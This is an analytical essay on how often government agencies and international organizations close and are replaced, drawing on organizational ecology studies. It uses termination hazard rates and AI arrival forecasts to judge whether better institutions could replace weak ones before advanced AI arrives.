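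Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, tested the founding prediction on American labour unions from 1836 to 1985, and Singh and Lumsden count their study among the strongest evidence for it. Most tests on other populations also agree with the theory, but the basic model can reproduce growth to a peak but not a collapse after it. Carroll describes research on the US car industry that found 2,149 producers between 1885 and 1981, with almost 350 operating at the peak around 1910 and fewer than 50 in 1945. Researchers added the finding that organizations founded in crowded times die at higher rates throughout their lives, but this effect is usually too weak to explain such a steep fall.

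The sociologist Lynne Zucker also objected that ecologists infer familiarity from the number of organizations without observing it. Carroll answered that researchers have to infer attitudes from a model because they can't survey people who lived a century ago. Others objected that a simple count gives a tiny firm the same weight as a huge one. When Barnett and Amburgey took size into account in a study of early telephone companies, the predicted pattern did not appear.

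If the theory is even roughly right, death rates can rise or fall without any change in how good the organizations are. It also implies that the first institutions of a new kind are the most likely to fail, because people aren't used to them yet. Carroll observes that many industries start out looking like social movements, full of people devoted to a cause. A new kind of public body may likewise need committed founders long before it has an established place in government.

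### Does the theory fit large and public organizations?

Restaurants and newspapers are very different from finance ministries. Critics of organizational ecology often argue that its researchers study small, unimportant organizations, and that large ones have enough power to shape their surroundings and escape selection.

Ecologists have two reasonable replies. One is that leaving out small organizations would distort the results, because many large ones began small. Carroll notes that a study of car makers that ignored firms producing fewer than ten cars a year would have missed the beginnings of Buick and Olds. The other is that large organizations do disappear. Singh and Lumsden point out that well over 100 companies left the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, in five years during the 1980s. But many of those companies had merged, changed owners or shrunk rather than died,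 and Singh and Lumsden concede that selection probably matters less for very large organizations.

Neither reply helps much with governing institutions. A national nuclear regulator starts with legal powers and no domestic rivals, so the theory's account of competition hardly applies to it. The account of inertia may apply more strongly to public bodies than to firms, because courts, auditors and legislatures demand more accountability from public bodies than most customers demand from a business.

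Singh and Lumsden describe a study of local newspapers by Carroll and Huo, which suggests that even among businesses, the causes of survival can differ from the causes of good performance and can include politics. Market conditions, such as customers and competitors, affected a newspaper's circulation more than they affected foundings and closures. Political turmoil affected foundings and closures but not circulation. Private rule-making bodies, which often have rivals, should fit the original theory better than public agencies do. Political scientists have tested parts of the theory directly on US federal agencies.

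### Competition and the Red Queen

William Barnett offers a more hopeful account of how competition affects the organizations that survive it. He named it after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. An organization under pressure from rivals looks for improvements until it can cope again. Its improvements put more pressure on the rivals, which then have to improve as well. Each may seem to stand still relative to the others while all of them become stronger. In this account, competition leads organizations to adapt as well as eliminating weak ones, so rivalry could lend some support to the hopeful argument even where few organizations die.

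Barnett and Morten Hansen tested the idea on the history of retail banks in Illinois. Banks that had recently faced competition were less likely to fail, while those that had faced it only in the distant past were more likely to fail. This suggests that the second group kept acting on lessons that no longer applied.

In later work on computer manufacturers, Barnett and Elizabeth Pontikes found that companies that had survived a history of competition were more likely than others to enter new markets, even though doing so was especially risky for them. These companies were well suited to their existing market. Barnett and Pontikes suggest that managers took past success as evidence of a general ability to succeed, when much of it was specific to the market they knew.

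Most public agencies have no direct rivals, so competition neither strengthens them nor traps them in methods suited to past rivals. Some agencies do compete, such as an intelligence service that has spent decades contending with a foreign counterpart. That service may be very capable as a result, but its record is weak evidence of how it would handle an AI system that behaves unlike any opponent it has faced.

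## How often governing organizations die and are replaced

Weak institutions can lose their place by shrinking or by losing users to a rival, but closure is the easiest exit to count. Political scientists have counted closures among US federal agencies and international organizations, and their results differ widely. About 15% of the federal agencies in one study disappeared in fifty years, compared with nearly 60% in another over about the same time. Most of the difference comes from which organizations the researchers included and what they counted as a death.

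### Two counts of US federal agencies

Herbert Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, checked how many of 175 agencies in the executive departments of the US government in 1923 still existed in 1973. He found that 148 had survived and 27, or about 15%, had not. Kaufman counted an agency as surviving if it had kept its boundaries without a break, even if its name or duties had changed.

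Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, started from new agencies instead. He used the United States Government Manual, the official directory of the federal government, which has an appendix of agencies that have ended since 1933. He found 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory commissions, multilateral bodies and educational or research institutions. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended.

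Lewis puts the share of agencies terminated at 62% and the share still alive at 38%, but his counts support a lower termination rate. 251 terminations among 426 agencies is 59%, as is the 251 among 423 used in his statistical models. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his paper, also gives 59%. Lewis does not explain the discrepancy. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, later reanalysed the data after correcting some entries and removing two courts and the agencies that were meant to be temporary. They counted 227 terminations among 398 agencies, or 57%.

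Kaufman acknowledged that his method favoured survivors. He compared lists of agencies from 1923 and 1973, so an agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 appears in neither. Such agencies were common. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced the 63 federal organizations that date from Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that about 54% lasted twelve years or less.

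Lewis's count is skewed the other way because it leaves out every agency already established in 1946, including some that dated from the nineteenth century. It therefore describes what happens to new agencies. He warns against assuming that older agencies were more durable, because people remember the ones that still exist and forget those that don't, such as the US Shipping Board. His warning is fair for the full set of agencies that existed in 1900. But those still open in 1946 had already outlived many others, and Lewis's data don't show how fast they closed afterwards.

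### From percentages to yearly hazards

Comparing the studies requires a common measure, the yearly termination hazard. If the hazard h stays the same every year, the share of a group that survives for T years is (1 − h)^T. For Kaufman's agencies this gives

h = 1 − (148/175)^(1/50) ≈ 0.33% a year

This formula doesn't suit Lewis's agencies, because they opened at different times. An agency that opened in 1990 had only seven years in which to close before his study ended. The remedy is to divide the number of deaths by the number of agency-years, where one agency open for one year counts as one. The Office of Technology Assessment, open from 1972 to 1995, contributes 23. Lewis's data cover 6,550 agency-years, so

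h = 251/6,550 ≈ 3.8% a year

Carpenter and Lewis's corrected data show 227 deaths in 6,299 agency-years, a rate of 3.6% a year. The New Deal organizations had 47 deaths in 1,854 agency-years by 2007, or 2.5% a year.

Published yearly rates can be much lower than these. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) reviewed twelve studies in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* and gave Lewis's rate as 1.2% a year. They seem to have divided the 62% by the study's roughly fifty years. That treats every agency as if it had existed for the whole period, and so understates the yearly risk of termination about threefold.

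The hazard also depends strongly on age, which an average does not show. At a steady 2.5% a year, 78% of the New Deal organizations would have survived their first ten years, but only slightly over half did. By the age of twelve, 34 of the 63 had closed, or about 6% a year. Of the remaining 29, 20 reached the age of fifty, which implies a hazard of only about 1% a year over those 38 years. The second estimate is rough because it rests on just nine closures, but the difference is large.

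Carpenter and Lewis found a similar decline among agencies founded after 1946, except that the hazard started fairly low and peaked at about five years before mostly falling. It rose again at about 28 years, but few agencies in the data were that old. This resembles the pattern ecologists found among organizations that start out with money or goodwill.

Age therefore explains much of the gap between 0.33% and 3.6%. Judging by the New Deal bodies, agencies that have survived their first decade or so close at around a quarter of the average rate for new agencies. Some of the remaining difference probably arises because many of Kaufman's agencies carried out basic functions of the state, and the rest comes from the definition of death.

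### When an agency closes but its work continues

Terminating a government agency does not always end its work. In 1995, Congress closed the US Bureau of Mines. Within three months more than 1,200 employees had lost their jobs, and most of the bureau's work ended. In the same year, Congress ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency but moved most of its staff and functions to the US Geological Survey.

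Lewis counts an agency as dead if the government eliminated it along with all its functions. He also counts it as dead if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff and some of its tasks carried on. Renaming an agency or moving it whole into a larger one does not count as a death. He applies a similar test to births. The National Archives and Records Service, set up in 1949, counts as new although it kept much of its predecessor's character. The Social Security Administration does not count as new in 1994, when it became independent, because it kept its name.

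Other researchers define death differently. Boin and colleagues count any merger or split as a death, but not a change of name and some functions. Some British studies use among the loosest definitions, counting renamings or changes in an agency's governing structure. One of these found that 109 of 153 agencies had ended within 23 years. Kuipers and colleagues give the example of the Dutch air traffic control agency, which the government renamed in 1998. The organization continued, but a researcher interested in political control over agencies could record the renaming as the end of one body and the start of another. Kuipers and colleagues conclude that scholars should stop using the language of life and death and record each type of change separately.

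Lewis writes that when an agency ends, its functions usually pass to another agency, though nobody seems to have counted how many of the 251 agencies in Lewis's data had a successor with the same task. The Interstate Commerce Commission's remaining work went to the new Surface Transportation Board. In October 1994, the Secretary of Agriculture abolished the Agricultural Stabilization and Conservation Service by memorandum, and the Consolidated Farm Service Agency took over its functions. The Council on Economic Policy, founded in 1973, lasted a year before the Economic Policy Board absorbed it, according to the Wilson Quarterly.

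Even abolishing a whole department might change little. When Republicans in Congress tried to eliminate the Department of Energy in the 1990s, Hazel O'Leary, who headed it, testified that most of its programmes would have to continue because the law required them. She cited an official study of an earlier proposal, which estimated that cutting the secretary's office and staff would save only $3.5 million. O'Leary had an obvious interest in defending her department, but Carpenter and Lewis report that research on reorganizations also finds that they rarely save as much as their backers promise.

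The annual hazard of 3.6% is therefore an upper estimate of how often the US government ends both a new agency and its work. If, say, a quarter of terminations ended both, the hazard would be about 0.9% a year.

The hopeful argument, though, depends more on whether a better organization takes over an agency's work than on whether the agency ends completely, since somebody still has to regulate railways or support farmers. A successor with new leaders and a new structure might be better, and Lewis argues that an agency's structure affects which politicians can influence it and what policies it carries out. But where a successor mostly inherits its predecessor's staff and routines, counting it as a replacement exaggerates how much the population of organizations has changed.

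### International organizations

International organizations are easier to trace because their members usually create and end them by formal agreement. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) lists 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. The list leaves out bodies set up by other international organizations, which tend to die faster. By 2015, 218 of the 561 (39%) had ceased to exist.

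They ended in several ways:

| How the organization ended | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 | League of Nations, replaced by the United Nations |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 | Warsaw Pact |
| It fell into disuse, with no activity for ten years | 48 | Conference of Independent African States |
| It merged with another body or joined a larger one | 40 | Two European space organizations, which formed the European Space Agency |
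| Its founding treaty expired | 4 | European Coal and Steel Community |

Of the organizations that died, 28% were formally replaced by a successor and another 18% became part of another organization. About half (110) had no formal successor of either kind, and how the remaining few died is unknown. Excluding successions and mergers, the share of all 561 organizations that died falls from 39% to 21%.

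Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts a succession as a death only if the new body differs significantly in its membership, mandate or functions. The Union of American Republics did not die by this definition when it became the Organization of American States in 1948, because not much changed. The 61 also leave out some real replacements because no functions were formally transferred. For example, the Conference of Independent African States gradually fell into disuse after African governments founded the Organization of African Unity in 1963.

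Replacement can also take a long time. A secretariat founded in 1902 to standardize drug names stopped operating during the First World War. Efforts resumed between the wars, but there was no lasting replacement until after 1948, when the World Health Organization took over the work.

Of the 218 international organizations that died, 22% did so within ten years of founding and 51% within twenty. Their average age at death was 23 years. This understates the life expectancy of an international organization because it leaves out those still alive, some of which are well over a century old. Here too, the risk of death fell with age, and it levelled off at about fifty years.

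### The survival of the major bodies

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 561 organizations range from the United Nations to small, little-known commissions. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, separated major bodies from minor ones in a similar dataset of 534 organizations. They called a body major if it met at least one of three conditions: half of the world's states belonged to it at some point, it had strong powers such as a court or arbitration system, or it employed at least fifty staff. The dataset lists 16 of the 153 major bodies (10%) as dead, compared with 33% of the minor ones. None of the eleven bodies that met all three conditions had died.

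Dijkstra and Debre then checked the records by hand and added five more, including the League of Nations and the International Refugee Organization, for a total of 21 deaths since 1815. They admit that several cases are borderline, and the list includes a commission on pollution in the Moselle river that, they note, still has a working secretariat in Trier. They are confident only that the true number is between one and two dozen.

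It can be hard to tell when an organization died. Dijkstra and Debre counted the Arab Maghreb Union as dead because its members had not held a full meeting since 2007, although its secretariat was still open. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni writes that it stopped meeting in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012.

The definition of death lowers the count of major deaths, as it does for the rest of this dataset. Dijkstra and Debre generally leave out organizations that continued under another name or inside another body, reasoning that nobody was challenging their existence. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which the World Trade Organization replaced, is therefore not among the 21. Counting such cases would raise the death rate of major bodies, but member states planned these changes to keep the cooperation going.

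Even among the 21, at least six handed their work to a successor. The League is the best-known case. The United Nations took over its buildings, archives and library and hired about 200 of its officials. But it had a new charter and differed from the League in the membership and powers that mattered most for collective security. Its members included the United States, which had never joined the League, and the Soviet Union, which the League had expelled.

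A successor can also begin with far fewer resources than the body it replaces and be much weaker for a while. The International Refugee Organization had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949 and helped about 1.5 million displaced people before it closed in 1952. The UN High Commissioner for Refugees took up part of the task with a budget of $300,000, whereas the older body had spent $4.8 million on administration and about $151 million on operations. The High Commissioner's office later grew into a large organization.

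Dijkstra and Debre do not report how long each major organization existed, so the available figures don't give a precise yearly death rate. If the organizations existed for 30 to 50 years on average, 21 deaths would imply a rate of roughly 0.3% to 0.5% a year, close to Kaufman's rate for old US agencies.

### Deaths come in bursts

The death rate of international organizations varies widely by decade. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni calculated that 19% of existing organizations died in the 1910s, 25% in the 1930s and 29% in the 1940s. The share then fell to 5% in the 1980s and rose to 18% in the 1990s. The annual death rate was about 3.4% in the 1940s and 0.5% in the 1980s. Compounding the ten decades from the 1910s to the 2000s gives an average of about 1.8% a year. Half of the decades were close to that average, but the 1930s and 1940s were well above it, and the 1970s, 1980s and 2000s were below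 it.

The bursts are even sharper within regions. Among organizations whose members were all European, the death rate was 78% in the 1930s and 67% in the 1940s. In Africa, deaths peaked in the 1950s and 1960s, during decolonization.

New international organizations did not always appear as old ones died. Founding slowed markedly around the world wars and at the end of the Cold War, so the total number of organizations shrank between 1925 and 1944 and again in the 1990s. Governments founded many new ones immediately after each world war.

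Deaths among US agencies are more evenly spread. Lewis found some in almost every year from 1946 to 1997, though an agency's risk of being ended was about two and a half times as high in wartime as in peacetime. He attributes this to presidents rearranging agencies to mobilize for war, so many of the wartime deaths were probably reorganizations. Over the period, the government created about eight agencies a year and ended about five, so the total grew as new agencies were added to the old ones.

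### How firms compare

Firms close much more often. Official statistics for the European Union show that roughly 8% of businesses closed each year in the early 2020s. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics put the figure for 2023 at about 11%.

| Population | Basis for the estimate | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies alive in 1923 (Kaufman) | 27 of 175 gone after 50 years | 0.33% |
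| US agencies founded 1946–97 (Carpenter and Lewis) | 227 deaths in 6,299 agency-years | 3.6% |
| New Deal organizations (Boin and colleagues) | 47 deaths in 1,854 agency-years | 2.5% |
| International organizations, 1910s to 2000s (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni) | Deaths per decade | 0.5% to 3.4%, average 1.8% |
| Major international organizations (Dijkstra and Debre) | 21 deaths, with an assumed average life so far of 30 to 50 years | 0.3% to 0.5% |
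| Businesses in the European Union, early 2020s | Official statistics | about 8% |

In one respect, the table probably understates how much more often firms die than public bodies. The European Union doesn't count mergers, takeovers or restructurings as business deaths, but such events make up a large part of the deaths counted among public agencies. If agency deaths were defined as strictly, the hazard for new US agencies would be well below 3.6%.

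However, most firms are tiny, and many consist of one self-employed person. Larger firms close less often, so a firm with as many staff as a typical federal agency would have less than an 8% chance of closing in a given year. Young organizations close more often than old ones. In the United States, about half of new private workplaces close within five years, or about 13% a year. New Deal organizations closed at about half that rate in their first twelve years, and many of those had been emergency measures. Public organizations become very hard to close only after this early period, and most of the large governing institutions people worry about are well past it.

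## How much replacement fits into the time before advanced AI

The fifth premise of the hopeful argument is that better institutions replace enough weak ones before advanced AI arrives. Whether they do depends on when AI arrives, how often institutions close, and how long a successor takes to start working. Proponents tend to leave out the last factor.

### When advanced AI might arrive

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week examination in 2026 by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next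 year.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which most government work lacks. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

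Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, brought its forecasts forward, mainly because of METR's finding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such automation is harder than doing most cognitive work as well as people, so advanced AI could come sooner.

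These forecasts deserve some caution. The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Even the most aggressive version of its earlier model put the chance of an acceleration this large by November 2026 below 4%, so either the model was wrong or METR's estimate is too high. The group's forecasts have also moved a lot within the year, and they could move later again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

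The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment, and got much later dates. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, was 2047.

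There are also theoretical reasons to expect a slower arrival. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without additional researchers or computing power. In their model, this requires each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, although they think the figure has been rising. They add that political and regulatory constraints could slow the deployment of AI even if research does accelerate.

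One way to choose between these forecasts is by past accuracy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated progress, but by less. Its median expert expected that, by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, METR measured a model at just over three hours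 on the same measure.

The plausible range therefore runs from late 2027 to about 2050, and the earlier half deserves more weight because the people who gave the later dates have mostly erred by expecting too little of AI. Their record doesn't settle the question, because Todd scored mainly benchmarks and revenue, and notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output yet. AI that excels at mathematics may still take years to handle all the work of, say, a planning department.

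### How many institutions would close by then

If institutions close at a constant yearly hazard, and a successor takes the place of each one that closes, the share of the original population replaced after a given number of years is

share replaced = 1 − exp(−hazard × years)

The formula assumes that closures happen evenly through the year, so it gives slightly lower figures than yearly compounding when hazards are high. The table applies the formula to rates close to historical ones, counting from the end of 2026.

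| Yearly hazard | Comparable to | By end of 2027 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2039 | By end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | Old US agencies (Kaufman) | 0.3% | 1.6% | 4% | 8% |
| 2% | Average for international organizations | 2% | 9.5% | 23% | 38% |
| 3.3% | Ten times Kaufman's rate; roughly the rate for new US agencies | 3% | 15% | 35% | 55% |
| 10% | Slightly above the rate for businesses in the European Union | 10% | 39% | 73% | 91% |

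If AI-driven change made long-established agencies close ten times as often as Kaufman found, 85% of them would still exist after five years. For half of them to be replaced in that time, the closure hazard would have to be about 14% a year, or 42 times Kaufman's rate. International organizations as a whole did not come close to this even in the 1940s, when their closure rate was highest. Those with only European members reached around 15% a year in the 1930s, but governments were founding few replacements at the time.

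These figures are also generous to the hopeful argument because they don't show which institutions close. In a country with 100 old agencies, half of them competent, the best possible case is that every agency that closes is weak and every successor is competent. At Kaufman's rate, the competent share would then rise from 50% to just under 52% in five years. At ten times his rate, it would reach 65%. That would be a real improvement, but it requires a tenfold rise in closures on top of the best-case assumptions.

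### How long a new body takes to start working

A successor institution needs a statute, a budget and staff, and then experience before it does the job well. Recent attempts to govern AI give some idea of how long the early steps take.

In April 2023, the UK government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models with £100 million in funding. Seven months later, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The institute published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the taskforce was announced. The government could move this quickly partly because it did not ask Parliament for new powers. The institute relied on companies agreeing to share their models, and it could not stop a company from releasing one.

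The European Union took much longer to establish binding powers. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers added specific rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, during the negotiations. The Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, and the Act entered into force that August. The office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, about two and a half years after it was set up and more than five years after the Commission proposed the Act.

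The US Congress has not yet created a regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Representatives introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious frontier AI bills, each of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Congress has passed none of the three, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

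The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Even if the new Congress passed it in its first week, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to have overtaken human AI researchers by then.

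International rule-making is even slower. In November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments at a UN arms conference agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, but they have yet to agree on the rules.

The White House has acted much faster than any of these. *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that President Trump announced the body a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. By early December, two months later, it had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But the president relied on existing officials to run it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the body. The next president can also easily abolish a body created this quickly.

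| Body or rules | Starting point | Stage reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Super Intelligence Force | Trump's meeting with companies, about October 2026 | Deadline for companies to hire auditors | About 2 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taskforce announced, April 2023 | First published test results | 13 months |
| EU AI Office | AI Act proposed, April 2021 | Power to enforce rules for general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months |
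| US frontier AI regulator | First FRONTIER bill, July 2026 | Bills pending | Over 4 months so far |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Talks begin, 2013 | Agreement to start drafting | 13 years |

These cases are few, and all concern AI. Governments consider AI urgent, so other fields may well be slower. The fast bodies relied on voluntary cooperation or existing authority, while the slow ones needed a legislature or many governments to agree to new binding rules. A replacement for a drug regulator or financial supervisor would also need binding powers, but it could avoid some of the delay by inheriting its predecessor's statute.

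If a successor needs three years to become effective, only institutions that close by the end of 2028 would have working replacements by the end of 2031. The share replaced by then falls from 15% to 6% at ten times Kaufman's rate, and from 39% to 18% at a hazard of 10%. If advanced AI arrives at the end of 2027, the share is zero at any hazard, unless the successors are already being built.

Because of this delay, about a quarter of all institutions would be less than three years old and not yet fully effective at any time after the first three years, assuming a hazard of 10%. Faster turnover brings in better institutions sooner, if they are indeed better, but it also leaves more public functions to inexperienced institutions, which would put a government in a poor position when advanced AI arrives.

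### Is three years too short?

One participant in an online debate about AI risk argued that making institutions more competent is not a workable route to safety if AI that threatens human survival arrives less than about three years after AI that can greatly improve institutions. The participant found it hard to imagine large institutional changes in less time, even with AI's help. The argument applies to reforming existing institutions as much as to replacing them.

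The three-year figure is a guess, and governments have sometimes moved faster. The US Department of Homeland Security opened in March 2003, about 18 months after the September 11 attacks, and combined all or part of 22 agencies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had become part of the department, responded badly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. People still disagree about how much the merger contributed, but the case shows that a government can carry out a huge reorganization in under three years and still have trouble making it work.

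So three years seems about right for a large institution that has to be effective, and too pessimistic for a small one with a narrow task, as the UK institute shows. The argument also lacks a start date for the three years. Current models can already draft legislation and analyse case files, so some of that time may have passed. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, little of it remains.

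### Replacing only the institutions that matter most

A defender of the hopeful argument could reply that the world does not need to replace half of its institutions. Perhaps ten matter most for advanced AI, such as a few regulators, security agencies and international bodies. If so, the average for all institutions is irrelevant.

But selection is not directed at the ten institutions that matter. At Kaufman's rate, each has a 1.6% chance of closing within five years. If their closures are independent, there is about a 15% chance that at least one closes and a negligible chance that most do. Someone would have to deliberately identify and replace the weak ones. That is a reasonable plan, but the hopeful argument was that selection would make such plans unnecessary.

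The reply is stronger where the job is new. There is no old frontier AI regulator to replace, so only the time needed to found one counts. The UK institute's record suggests that a government that starts now could have a small expert body working within about a year, though one with strong legal powers would probably take longer.

### Using AI to found institutions faster

AI could also shorten the time it takes to found an institution. It can draft statutes, summarize public comments, screen job applicants, help train new staff and advise governments. The time saved depends on which steps were slow. If AI made half of the European Union's 5.3 years ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the process would still take 2.9 years. Drafting probably took much less than half of the 5.3 years. Governments and the European Parliament spent most of the first three years negotiating, and the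 law then set a two-year wait before enforcement, partly to give companies time to prepare.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about rapid technological progress in general. Even if technology speeds up a great deal, people still need time to think and talk, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. The effect is as if technology advanced at its normal pace while everyone was awake for less than two hours a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that some reforms of slow institutions are feasible only if people work on them before the acceleration, and suggest removing rules that needlessly keep governments from using advanced AI.

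Founding institutions faster lets them open at an earlier stage of AI development only if founding speeds up more than AI progress does. If AI progress has doubled in pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, and AI cuts the founding process from four years to two, a new body opens two years earlier but faces systems as advanced as it would have without either speedup.

Governments can shorten many of these delays without AI. Congress could reduce the SAFE AI Act's 18 months to six by changing a few words, although companies and the regulator would have less time to prepare. The Super Intelligence Force shows how quickly a determined executive can act. Founding a new body is usually slow because many people have to agree. A government can reduce that need only by consulting fewer people, which may make the new body less competent or easier to abolish.

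### If advanced AI comes later

The hopeful argument is strongest if advanced AI arrives late. If it arrives in 2050, ten times Kaufman's rate would replace 55% of old agencies by then, or 50% with a three-year founding delay. Even at the ordinary rate for international organizations, more than a third would be gone. Someone who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's median can therefore reasonably expect a lot of replacement in time, at least among the kinds of institution that close fairly often.

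However, a later arrival of advanced AI would leave more time for selection but probably less pressure driving it. The argument relies on rapid AI-driven change to raise the closure rate well above its historical level. If advanced AI takes until 2050, progress in the meantime will probably be slower and strain institutions less, so a tenfold rise in closures becomes less likely. At Kaufman's rate, only 8% of old agencies would have closed by 2050.

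Governments could also create more time by slowing AI development. Lifland and colleagues call for companies to pause or slow frontier AI, ideally followed by an international agreement. Such an agreement would give new institutions more time to form, but if the group's forecast for 2027 is right, mostly existing institutions will have to negotiate and enforce it.

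## What decides which public organizations are closed

To test whether weak institutions close more often than competent ones, researchers need a record of how well each institution was working before it closed. Very few studies have one. Most rely on official directories, which show when an agency opened and closed but not how well it did its job.

### Studies that measure performance

The best evidence comes from Britain. From 1988, the government moved much of the civil service's routine work, such as issuing passports and driving licences, into executive agencies, each with its own chief executive and published targets. *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, covers these agencies from 1989 to 2012 and finds that those that missed their targets were no more likely to be closed. Ministers were more likely to close agencies that earlier ministers had set up,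 particularly those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that depended less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to be closed. The agencies that replaced the closed ones performed no better.

These results count against the hopeful argument's premises that weak institutions close more often and that their replacements are better. The selection term and the founding term in the extended Price equation would both be close to zero.

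However, targets are an imperfect measure of competence. An agency can meet an easy target while neglecting work that isn't measured, and a minister may know about failings that the targets don't cover. Competence in a broader sense could still have affected which agencies closed.

Britain's 2010 review of public bodies suggests that ministers may not consider performance when they decide which bodies to close. The new coalition government reviewed 901 bodies and planned to abolish 192 and merge another 118. The first test was whether the country still needed a body's function. If it did, ministers would keep the body at arm's length from government only if its work was technical, required political impartiality or involved establishing facts independently. None of these tests concerned how well the body had worked, so a long record of success would not have helped it pass. One of the bodies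 abolished was the UK Film Council, which had helped to fund *The King's Speech*. The council closed about a month after the film won the Academy Award for best picture, though one good investment doesn't prove that the council was well run.

Ministers also have reasons to keep agencies they would like to control. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) describe a trade-off in which abolishing an arm's-length agency gives politicians more control but weakens their reputation for stable and credible government. They therefore expected agencies to last longer if politicians had created them to make a commitment believable. The usual example is a central bank created to keep inflation low. This would protect some institutions because of their purpose, regardless of how well they perform.

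No study of US federal agencies appears to have examined the link between performance and closure as directly as James and colleagues did. The closest evidence is about budgets. The Bush administration scored federal programmes on their management and results, and John Gilmour and David Lewis found in 2006 that the president tended to propose somewhat more generous budgets for programmes with better scores, at least among small and medium-sized ones. Performance may therefore have some effect on which programmes grow, even if it has little effect on which agencies close.

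### Changes of party and leader

Lewis doubts that politicians can judge an agency's performance separately from its politics. In the early 1950s, congressional investigators found that outsiders had influenced lending by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a large federal lender. Both parties agreed about the problem, but Democrats wanted to keep the corporation and put it under a single administrator, while Republicans called it part of an "influence racket" and wanted to abolish it. After the Republicans won the 1952 elections, Congress voted to wind it up.

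In other cases, an agency's work made people hostile to it, though no one had shown that the work was bad. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics had published cotton price forecasts that some members of Congress disliked, and its community survey in Mississippi had angered southern conservatives by touching on race. The conservative Farm Bureau Federation had long opposed the bureau. Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished it and divided its functions between two other agencies.

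Lewis argues that opponents who fail to prevent an agency's creation will try to close it when they gain power. Carpenter and Lewis estimated the size of this effect for agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. The table shows their estimates as multiples of the yearly risk of closure, along with two from a study, described below, of independent agencies.

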